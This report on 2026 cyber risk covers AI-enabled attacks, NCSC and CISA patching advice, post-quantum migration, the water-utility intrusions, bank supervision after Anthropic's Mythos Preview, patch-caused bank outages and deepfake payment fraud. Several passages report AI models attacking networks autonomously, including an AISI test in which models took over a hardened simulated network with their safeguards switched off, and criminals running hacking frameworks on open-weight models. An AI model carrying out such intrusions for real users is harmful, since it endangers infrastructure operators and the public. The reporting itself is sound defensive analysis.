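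The following month, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint "call to action", which the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) dates to 22 June. In guidance for network defenders, New Zealand's NCSC describes effective security controls as the best defence while more flaws come to light, and asks organisations to check that they can detect and contain an intruder.

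Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the UK agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, plan its next step and learn from failures. Developers had built these frameworks for security testing, and criminals ran them cheaply with open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

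The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so a defender who is watching can spot them easily, though later versions may be quieter. The noise helps a company with staff to watch its network much more than a utility with nobody on duty at night.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder test than the simulated attacks it had used in April and May. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were responding, and a mistake in the network's set-up made the start easier than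 intended.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own, and expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. He did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

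| | NCSC advice in May 2026 | NCSC advice in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that face the internet | Patch these first | Disconnect those that don't need to be online, and know who owns the rest |
| Speed | Update automatically where possible, otherwise rank by risk | Deal with flaws within hours, not days |
| Equipment that nobody can patch | Replace it or bring it back under support | Replace it or take it offline, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside |
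| Damage from a break-in | Strengthen basic security | Watch continuously, keep tested backups, and rehearse isolation and recovery |

Few water companies could test and install a patch within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes the advice as "addressing" flaws within hours, which allows them to block outside access first and patch later. In October, the NCSC similarly advised organisations affected by the PHP flaws to consider taking a system offline if they couldn't fix it immediately. A hospital can't take the system that holds its patients' test results offline for a day, as a shop could with its website.

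### Deadlines for US federal agencies

CISA sets patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, a task that section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 also covers. In May, before the order, Infosecurity Magazine cited a Reuters report that CISA officials were considering cutting the deadlines from an average of three weeks to three days. CISA has since set a deadline that short at least once, for one of the two Ivanti flaws.

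Haber doubted that most organisations could meet a three-day limit. He pointed to old systems, unclear ownership and recent staff cuts at agencies, which "no mandate can eliminate overnight". His company sells security products, so he gains if agencies buy more of them, but his objection follows from the steps above, because an agency without an inventory can't patch machines it doesn't know about.

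Setting different deadlines for different flaws seems better than a three-day limit on everything, which would take staff away from the few flaws that attackers are using. Hospitals and utilities don't have to follow CISA's deadlines, but they can use them as a free guide to which flaws are urgent.

### Moving to new encryption

Operators also have to replace much of their encryption, because a future quantum computer could break many of the methods in use today. The replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, are designed to withstand such a computer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026 to speed up the change. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order provides infrastructure operators with help planning their move and directs officials to propose rules that would require federal contractors to comply with the new standards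 by 31 December 2030.

On 2 December the government gave AI as another reason to hurry. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the two other agencies said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat.

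The statement describes an effort to bring AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and infrastructure operators together to harden and modernise their systems. The reason given is "the inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities", including by criminals, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The administration also promised operators the information they need to upgrade. But the statement contains no timetable or technical requirements and doesn't name the affected cryptography, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out.

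The security researcher Christopher Soghoian criticised this silence. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, published one statement the next day, but it named no algorithms either. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says he understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. A hospital therefore can't tell whether the weakness affects its patient records or something it doesn't use.

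As with an unpatched flaw, the reason for secrecy is that naming the weak method would help attackers before anyone could replace it. Secrecy also harms operators less than it might, because they are advised to move to the new standards whichever method is weak. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still told businesses to move quickly.

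A utility starts this job with an inventory too, because remote logins, websites and the check a controller runs before accepting an update all use encryption. If nobody can change the encryption method in an old controller, the utility has to replace or isolate the controller. That could cost a small utility far more than a year of ordinary patching.

### The attacks on American water utilities

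In late July 2026, intruders began taking over programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, at water and wastewater plants across the United States. According to Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026), the FBI found that the intruders connected to controllers that were reachable from the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. The utilities could then no longer monitor or control their equipment.

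Some plants reported flooding and others lost pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and some ran their plants by hand.

Intruders got into more than 30 municipal facilities in Minnesota alone. On 4 August, unnamed sources told ABC News of possible intrusions in at least a dozen states, but its report, *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026), found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment. CISA later counted more than 100 systems targeted in July. These figures don't show how many plants lost control of their systems or suffered damage.

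Suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, but the US government has not publicly confirmed who was responsible. The method had been used in November 2023, when an Iranian-backed group disabled a device that regulated water pressure at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. In April 2026 CISA warned that hackers linked to Iran were targeting water infrastructure. Utilities therefore had a well-known example more than two years before the attack and a specific warning three months before it.

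Officials stressed that such attacks don't need AI, and the method the FBI described supports this. An intruder who can reach a controller and change its password doesn't need to find a flaw or write an exploit. AI could still make such attacks more common, because an automated framework can search for exposed controllers continuously at little cost.

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised utilities to put controllers behind a firewall or secure gateway, set strong passwords, and accept commands only from approved devices. These steps don't depend on a new patch and cost far less than a new treatment plant. A utility could have taken them after the April warning if it had someone who knew how or money to hire a contractor.

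Moore said operators have remote connections partly because few attacks on such equipment become public. The attacks also weaken that reason, since utility managers can now name more than one plant that flooded.

### Who pays for the work

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and these often lack defences, according to security experts quoted in CBS News's *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Small systems pay more per customer for the same protection. If a security technician costs $100,000 a year, a utility with 100,000 households has to add $1 to each annual bill, while one with 1,000 households has to add $100. Ten small utilities could share a technician if somebody organised it.

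Federal funding has been small by comparison. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. Even if all of it had gone to water systems, each system would have received about $1,600 a year. Executive Order 14409 added no new money, and CISA is itself short of staff.

Information-sharing centres are cheaper, but they also need funding. During the July attacks, WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, sent its members a warning from Minnesota's state intelligence centre that linked the intrusions to the campaign CISA had described in April. A utility outside WaterISAC would have had to wait for a public notice. State and local governments have their own centre, the Multi-State ISAC, which lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership. Fees are most likely to deter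 small towns with no security staff.

After the attacks, the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) said utilities needed timely warnings, expertise, training and money. It also supported nationwide minimum requirements, provided that water professionals help to write them and that they allow for differences in utilities' size. This support is notable because the requirements would apply to the AWWA's own members, though they would obviously prefer rules they had helped to write. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for both stricter oversight and more money.

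There is a strong case for paying for cyber defences out of national taxes when the attacker may be a foreign state, as countries do for air defences. The argument also applies in the UK, where the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed 75% of them were linked to states, according to Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026). Government help may lead utilities to do less for themselves, but a grant for specific work, such as installing a firewall, avoids much of this problem.

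The UK has mostly chosen small subsidies and free services. In November it announced a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a small or medium-sized firm's first certification under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections. If the average subsidy were £300, the fund would cover 8,000 firms. A firm may learn what protections it lacks by getting certified, but the fund doesn't pay anyone to install patches the following year.

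The NCSC's free Early Warning service notifies organisations when data it receives suggests that someone has attacked them. According to ITPro, it alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins in a year. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment rose by 52%. The service is efficient because one agency can watch for signs of attack at thousands of organisations, but an alert helps only if someone at the organisation reads it and knows what to do next.

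### How much a central body can do

The UK government wants to build automated cyber defence on a national scale through Cyber Shield, a five-year programme. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides the core platform and data, and companies build the defensive tools. The agency imagines "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses in systems and "blue" ones that respond to attacks as they happen. A related government project, DROMOS, has already used frontier AI to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of possible flaws.

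A shared national system could help most where organisations can't afford their own experts. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence while poorer ones fall behind and attract more attacks. The system could narrow that gap if it reached small utilities as well as ministries. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to the findings, which could "disappear into the abyss" if nobody acted on them.

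Automated defence is riskier around machinery. Suppose a blue agent detects an unusual command to a pump and cuts off the controller. This prevents a flood if the command came from an intruder, but may stop the water if it came from an engineer responding to a large fire. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports the programme but warns that the wrong defensive action there can do as much damage as an attack.

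The NCSC's David Chismon has said that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. For the next few years, it is probably safer for a central body to find exposed controllers, send warnings and supply well-tested tools, while operators decide when to stop a pump. Each operator would still need someone who can answer the phone and carry out the work.

Estonia's 2026 doctrine of a "Minimum Viable State" calls for choosing a small set of essential functions in advance and making sure they keep working when an attack makes others fail. A government that can't protect every system equally can then focus its money and practice time on those functions first. The name adapts the business term "minimum viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that customers can use.

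The two approaches can work together, because a national shield may stop some attacks and a list of essential functions helps limit the damage from the rest. The list is hard to draw up because somebody has to decide what to leave off. A water company could keep pressure and treatment going by hand and let online billing wait, and few customers would mind. A health service would face a harder choice about which clinics could close for a week, and it would be better to settle that before an attack.

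## Banks and their supervisors

A bank that neglects its security must answer to a supervisor, a public body that can read its records, question its staff and order changes. If governments can solve the problem of connected firms by making each one protect itself, they should be able to do so in banking.

Banks also depend on companies that supervisors find harder to oversee. Banks send money through shared payment systems and rent computing power from the same few cloud providers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes a Federal Reserve research paper's finding that nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and cybersecurity services. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said in April that banks were "rather well-protected" but that not everything they rely on was, according to American Banker's *'Knock on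 wood'*.

### From one supplier to the payment system

Suppose 200 small banks rent their core banking system, the program that keeps account balances and records payments, from one supplier. The supplier's engineers can log in to every bank's system to make repairs. An intruder steals one engineer's password and, on payday, encrypts the account records of 40 banks. Those banks no longer know how much money each customer has, so they stop sending payments.

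The payment system still works, but banks that never used the supplier are affected too. One of them expected $500 million from the 40 banks that day and planned to use it to pay the $450 million it owed to others. It now has to borrow the money or delay its payments, although nobody has broken into its computers. The payment system's operator may also disconnect all 200 banks because it can't tell which ones are safe.

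In July 2024, criminals attacked C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small banks in India, with ransomware. This is software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money. The operator of India's retail payment network cut C-Edge off for about a day to protect the rest of the network, which left customers of nearly 300 small banks unable to use it.

A supervisor could have inspected every one of those banks and found the bank's own computers in good order. A bigger attack could also do financial damage. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund analysis, which suggests that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

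### The warning of 7 April

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent private meeting. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems. The firm advised companies to take steps such as patching faster and checking suppliers more closely, and acknowledged that this advice was not new.

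A meeting like this requires almost no resources and can get a chief executive to release money and staff the same week. But this one created no legal duty, and the thousands of banks that weren't invited had to learn about the threat in other ways.

Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, including China, Japan, India and Singapore. Anthropic agreed to his request to brief the board's members on weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in the financial system's defences, according to Verdict's *Mythos changes the landscape for vulnerability management*.

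Arranging access to the model was harder than arranging a briefing. At the end of May, Bailey said British banks had still not worked out how to get it. He argued that a purely national approach couldn't work because banks in different countries are so closely connected. Two weeks later, the US export controls cut off foreigners altogether. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

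In late May the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, told banks to fix flaws faster, while US regulators set no formal expectations, as Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. Some Asian supervisors already had rules to build on. Singapore's central bank, for example, legally requires banks to install security patches within a time that suits the risk.

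### How much faster banks now patch

Banks that tested Mythos Preview found several hundred to several thousand flaws of low or moderate severity, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Star. They also said that banks had patched some flaws within days that might previously have waited weeks, and that banks expected to take systems offline more often. The sources described individual cases of faster patching, so banks may still have fixed most flaws at the old pace.

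Evidence from named companies mostly concerns plans. *JPMorgan's Mythos memo is the one you should actually read*, by the security company Zafran, discusses a letter JPMorgan Chase wrote on preparing for such models. The bank wants its teams to answer "where are we exposed?" within minutes instead of days when a new threat appears. This target covers only how fast the bank finds the affected machines, which is the first step in repairing them.

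FIS, which supplies technology to banks, has started issuing monthly security patches and is more than doubling its cybersecurity spending (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). This may do more for the sector than one bank's efforts because a single patch from FIS can protect many customers. But on a strictly monthly schedule, a fix ready the day after a release would wait about four weeks, so the worst flaws still need emergency patches.

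Supervisors could ask each bank how long it takes, after a patch is released, to install it on every affected machine, and publish the median for the sector. Raj Abrol similarly suggests in *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry* that bank directors should know the median repair time for each of their bank's ten most critical services, and which suppliers could bring those services down.

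### What supervisors can compel

Supervisors have a range of tools, and they differ most in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Tool | Who has to take part | What follows a refusal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examinations | Every supervised bank, and many of the companies that run systems for banks | Private demands, then formal orders and fines | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
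| CBEST attack simulations (UK) | Firms the regulators choose | Regulators use their ordinary powers over the firm | Suppliers that don't let the testers in |
| Sector exercises | Mostly volunteers, though the ECB can require its banks to take part | Usually nothing | Problems the organisers didn't think of |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU), for financial firms | Nearly all of them | Orders and penalties from national authorities | How quickly a supplier writes a patch |
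| The same act, for critical suppliers | Companies that the EU's financial authorities designate | Daily penalties for withholding information or blocking an inspection, but none for rejecting advice | Suppliers without a designation |
| Critical third-party rules (UK) | Companies that the Treasury designates | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms, but no fines | Suppliers without a designation |

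In an examination, officials read a bank's patching records, interview its staff and check a sample of its systems. They can find that the bank has no complete inventory of its systems, or has left known flaws unpatched for months. US law also lets the banking agencies examine companies that run systems for banks, so one examination of a core banking supplier can reveal a weakness that affects hundreds of banks.

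Attack simulations test whether the defences in those records work. In CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme, a bank and its regulators first pick the services whose failure would do the most harm. A specialist firm then studies who might attack the bank and how. A second team imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, while only a few employees know about the test. Afterwards the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisors. Hong Kong's banking regulator has a similar scheme.

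Simulated attacks take months to prepare and carry out, so a bank may go years between them. Warren's letter cites security experts who think AI is making the current standards for such tests outdated. Banks could run cheap automated attacks between the full simulations, ideally on a copy of their systems, because an AI agent attacking the live systems could go too far and stop payments.

Sector exercises let banks practise what none of them can test alone, such as working out who decides to disconnect a bank and what to tell the public. In 2024 the ECB told 109 banks to assume that their defences had failed and that an attacker had damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them described how they would recover, and 28 had to carry out a real recovery test. A bank that passes such a test has shown only that it can recover from the attack the organisers chose.

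The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turns much of this into law. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, include security terms in their contracts with them and report major incidents within hours. The most important firms must also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years and involve the suppliers whose systems the test covers.

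DORA also allows EU authorities to inspect suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If a designated company ignores the authorities' advice, national supervisors can eventually make banks stop using its services. This threat is credible against a supplier that banks can replace, but much less so against a large cloud provider, because ordering every bank to leave would cause the kind of disruption that DORA exists to prevent.

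The UK gave its regulators similar powers over critical suppliers, but the powers apply only after the Treasury designates a company. The rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had not designated any. Until it does, regulators can only press a bank to demand better security from its supplier, which works if the bank is a big enough customer.

### The gap between large and small banks

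JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were reportedly testing the model soon afterwards. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, said in a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, that banks of all sizes were worried about access.

Large banks shared some of their findings with community and regional banks that lacked access, according to Quartz (2026). Sharing works well for flaws in software that both kinds of bank use, but it won't reveal problems specific to a small bank, such as an old supplier's account left open. Small banks also depend on their larger competitors to decide what to share and when. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2026) therefore contacted members of Glasswing in April to make sure the project considered community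 banks' needs.

Even with the model, a small bank could fix little by itself. Patel, in *A bank filed an SEC report over an AI chatbot*, cites an analysis that found three core banking suppliers serve more than 70% of US deposit-taking institutions. Patel sells AI products to banks and was writing about how slowly they can adopt AI, but the same dependence slows their patching, because a bank has to wait for its supplier to fix a flaw in the core system.

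Small banks have less power than a bank like JPMorgan Chase to get faster fixes from their suppliers. If a supplier of core banking systems has 1,000 customers of similar size, each one provides only 0.1% of its income. A small bank also can't easily threaten to leave, because moving every account to another system is slow and risky. Small banks would have more influence if they negotiated together, for instance by asking for the same maximum repair time in all their contracts.

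In September, Bowman said bank boards should take an active part in preventing cyberattacks, but that supervisors should adjust their demands to a bank's size and complexity, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. Adjusting the paperwork is sensible, since a bank with two technicians can't complete as much of it as a bank with 2,000. Relaxing the protections themselves for small banks is riskier, because an intruder may use a small bank to reach the payment network. Examining the core suppliers more strictly would avoid much of this problem, since it would improve small banks' security without adding to their technicians' work.

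### The Senate letter and the House hearing

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent her letter to Bessent on 3 June. She accused the administration of weakening bank supervision just as AI made attacks easier. She cited reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% and that CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce. She dismissed the April meeting as too little.

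Warren's most specific complaint concerns a rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed in October 2025. It would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many orders to banks. Poor cybersecurity could qualify only if it was likely to do material harm to the bank's finances. Warren argued that examiners would struggle to show this for a flaw that nobody had yet used.

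Figures published in November support her. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, according to The Standard's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). That is about 1.4%, so an examiner who picks one unpatched flaw can rarely call harm likely. But if a bank has 100 unpatched flaws, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use, there is about a 75% chance that attackers use at least one of them. This suggests that examiners should judge the whole backlog instead of arguing about each flaw, although attackers who use a flaw elsewhere won't necessarily use it to break into this bank.

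Another weakness is that the proposed test, as Warren describes it, covers only harm to the bank's own finances. It leaves out losses to customers and connected banks, the externality a supervisor is most needed to prevent.

Bowman had argued in her April speech that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, the kind that make banks fail. She also thought the guidance on suppliers had long been too vague. Her case for a narrower focus has some merit, because examiners have limited time and a bank busy answering minor criticisms has less time for patching. It is less convincing for cyber risk, which does not show up in a bank's accounts before an attack the way bad loans often do before a failure.

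Bowman and the heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration appeared before a House committee on 1 December, according to the witness list in House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, partly blamed a rollback of safeguards for a recent breach at the Treasury. The officials mostly defended their own agencies' security. OCC head Jonathan Gould said he had hired new technology and security chiefs and was checking the agency's public websites for weaknesses. Bowman said the Federal Reserve worked closely with banks to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws.

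The regulators discussed their agencies' computers, which is what they had been asked about. But in FedScoop's report of these exchanges, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, none of them says whether examiners can still make a bank fix a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, so Warren's criticism stands on that point. It is harder to tell whether the cuts have slowed patching at any bank, because neither side has published repair times from before and after the cuts.

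The regulators seem likely to continue in the same direction. The day before the hearing, the FDIC began reviewing its technology examinations, which it wants to focus more on financially significant threats, according to *FDIC Eyes Potential Overhaul Of Bank IT Exam Practices* (Hill, 2026). At the hearing, Gould did ask Congress for one new power, to sue banks in federal court. *OCC's Gould Asks For Power To Sue Banks In Federal Court* (Hill, 2026) explains that this could help the OCC avoid repeated legal challenges to its in-house proceedings.

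Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Warren will probably chair the Senate committee. The law firm Jones Walker, in *Oversight Is Coming* (2026), expects more hearings and demands for documents but few new laws, because the president is unlikely to sign them. A committee chair can still ask about repair times whenever a regulator or bank chief testifies.

### When the patch causes the outage

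On 16 November 2026, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks reported trouble with their accounts. JPMorgan said a software bug in its data-centre systems was delaying transactions, and that it had no evidence of a cyberattack. The problem had a small effect on other banks. U.S. Bank said its own systems were fine, but some transfers through Zelle, a payment network that many banks share, could be late, according to Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026).

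Six days later Bessent suggested that security patches were the cause and compared them to a vaccine that leaves your arm sore (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed recent glitches to AI-related security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Both men have an interest in this explanation, because customers will forgive glitches more readily if they come from an upgrade rather than neglect. JPMorgan mentioned a bug in its statement but didn't say that a patch had introduced it.

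Security updates can cause outages, though. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft's services failed for hours on 12 November 2026, partly because a new update interacted badly with software the company had changed four months earlier. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, so customers have far more changes to test. Yuval Itzchakov, who works for a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

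Whether a bank should test a patch before installing it depends mainly on whether attackers are already using the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in would cost the bank $100 million and an outage $10 million. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and two days of testing would reduce that to 0.5%, saving an average of $150,000 in outage costs. If attackers are using the flaw and have a 1% chance of getting in each day, the two-day delay costs an expected $2 million, so the bank should patch at once. If the daily chance is only 0.001%, the delay costs an expected $2,000 and the bank should test first. The two options have the same expected cost when the daily chance is 0.075%.

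Real banks can't estimate these chances so precisely, but they can use CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws to sort flaws into the two groups. They can also install a patch on a few machines first. Supervisors have another reason to avoid haste, because a faulty patch could stop many banks at once if they all installed it on the same night. Supervisors could ask banks that share a payment network to stagger the less urgent updates.

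Supervisors have so far pushed banks both to patch quickly and to avoid outages. The ECB wants faster repairs, and US officials have told the public to expect glitches. But the OCC and the Treasury were calling banks within minutes of the JPMorgan outage, and the OCC planned a detailed investigation, according to The Standard's sources. A bank could reasonably conclude that its supervisor will contact it sooner about a failed patch than about a late one.

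British rules handle the two risks more evenly. Banks must decide how long customers could go without each important service before suffering intolerable harm, then show that they can restore it within that time. An outage counts against this limit whether an intruder or a patch caused it. But the rules set no deadline for fixing flaws. SouthState Correspondent's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* points out that a bank can meet all its own patching deadlines and still suffer a break-in before they expire, and suggests that directors decide how much of that risk to accept.

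The limits may also need to be shorter. During the November outage, some worried customers reportedly withdrew cash. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned on the day of the outage that AI agents could eventually move customers' money at the first sign of trouble and start a bank run that lasts only minutes. A bank that took an hour to explain a failed patch could then lose deposits before telling customers their money was safe.

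## AI-assisted fraud and who bears the loss

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks a bank customer into transferring money to them, so the bank's computers can work perfectly and its security team has no break-in to find. AI makes the trick easier because cheap software can copy a voice or a face from a short recording.

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million. Most victims lose far less, but the frauds against them pass through the same few companies.

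### From an advert to an empty account

Suppose criminals use AI to make a video in which a famous businessman recommends an investment fund, and a retired teacher sees it on a social network. He leaves his phone number, and someone posing as an adviser rings him in the cloned voice of a manager at a genuine investment firm. The firm's number appears on his screen. He transfers £10,000, which arrives within seconds, and the criminals soon split it between other accounts and a cryptocurrency exchange.

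The social network could have checked who was paying for the advert, and whether the financial regulator had authorised them to sell investments. Criminals can get round these checks by hijacking a genuine advertiser's account, so platforms also need to look at the adverts themselves. One large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts in a trial that used shared intelligence, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association.

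A telephone company can block text messages that contain known scam links and calls from abroad that display a domestic number. It can do little about calls made through messaging apps, and few people would want it to listen to their calls for cloned voices. The teacher could have protected himself by hanging up and ringing the firm on a number he had found independently.

The teacher's own bank can compare the name he typed with the name on the receiving account. Britain calls this check Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. It works well when a criminal poses as the victim's builder and sends "new" bank details. It does not help the teacher, who typed exactly the company name the criminals gave him. UK Finance says people who trust the payee are likely to ignore warnings too.

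The bank's software may still flag a large payment to a new payee, but criminals often ask for small sums first, which makes the later, larger payments look normal. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives staff time to phone the customer and try to dissuade them. Some victims still insist on paying, so since July 2025 Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who won't believe they are being scammed.

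The £10,000 probably goes to a mule account, one whose owner lets criminals move money through it. Banks try to keep such accounts out by checking identity documents and asking new customers for a live picture of their face, but criminals can feed an AI-made video into the app instead of the camera's picture. Many mules are real people with real documents, so the receiving bank also has to watch for suspicious transfers, such as a student's account receiving £10,000 and sending it on ten minutes later. If the bank acts in time, it can freeze the money. British banks that sent scam payments recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

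### Why the companies share too little

Each company involved in a scam may see only part of it. The social network knows who placed the advert, the phone company knows about the call, and each bank sees one end of the payment. Each fact might look innocent on its own. But if a bank knew that a customer had been on the phone to a stranger for 40 minutes while setting up a new payee, it would have good reason to hold the payment. British mobile networks now send banks real-time warnings of this general kind through a scheme called Scam Signal.

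Banks already exchange a lot of information. In 2025, members of UK Finance shared more than 929,000 intelligence records, which UK Finance credits with saving £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. That is a modest return, but it excludes any savings from the separate system through which a victim's bank alerts the receiving bank so that it can freeze the money.

Frontier Economics found three obstacles to faster data sharing: the data is of little use until most firms take part, small firms pay more for the technology relative to what they gain, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. Each firm may sensibly wait for the others, and a legal duty to share could get them all to start together.

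### Making somebody pay

A company that has to refund victims saves money whenever it prevents a fraud. Until October 2024, British banks refunded victims mainly under a voluntary code. Banks that signed it returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while the others returned 17%. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for money mules.

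The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then required the two banks to share the cost equally so that both would invest in prevention (PSR, 2024). One firm that had not signed the code told Frontier Economics that the new liability led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm bought better detection software and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

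Under an equal split, each bank saves only half of the refunds it prevents, so it has too little incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a receiving bank could spend £70,000 on a check that prevents £100,000 of refunds. The two banks together would gain £30,000, but the receiving bank would save only £50,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the check. The split may also weaken the incentive for a bank that used to refund its customers in full, because the other bank now pays half. Still, receiving banks have a much stronger incentive than they had before, and a stronger one than British social networks and telephone companies have now.

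### Four sets of rules

Britain, Singapore, Australia and the EU have each decided differently which frauds count and who pays for them.

| | Fraud covered | Who pays the victim | Platforms and telecoms companies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | Transfers that a customer was tricked into making to another UK account | The sending bank, which recovers half from the receiving bank | No duty to refund | In force since 7 October 2024 |
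| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | Thefts after a customer enters login details on a fake website posing as a real organisation | The bank if it failed in its duties, otherwise the telecoms company if it failed in its own | Telecoms companies are second in line; platforms are left out | In force since 16 December 2024 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Scams in general | Companies that broke their duties | Both can be liable | Act passed in February 2025; duties bind a sector only after a minister designates it |
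| EU Payment Services Regulation | Mainly scams in which the criminal poses as the customer's bank | The customer's bank | A platform repays the bank if it knew of the fraudulent content and left it up | Provisional agreement in November 2025, with a transition period after adoption |

The British rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. A bank must normally refund them within five business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) had planned a £415,000 limit but chose the lower one partly to avoid endangering payment firms' finances. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) estimated that £85,000 would fully cover 99.8% of scams on Britain's main instant-payment system, and 90% of their value, if the other conditions were met.

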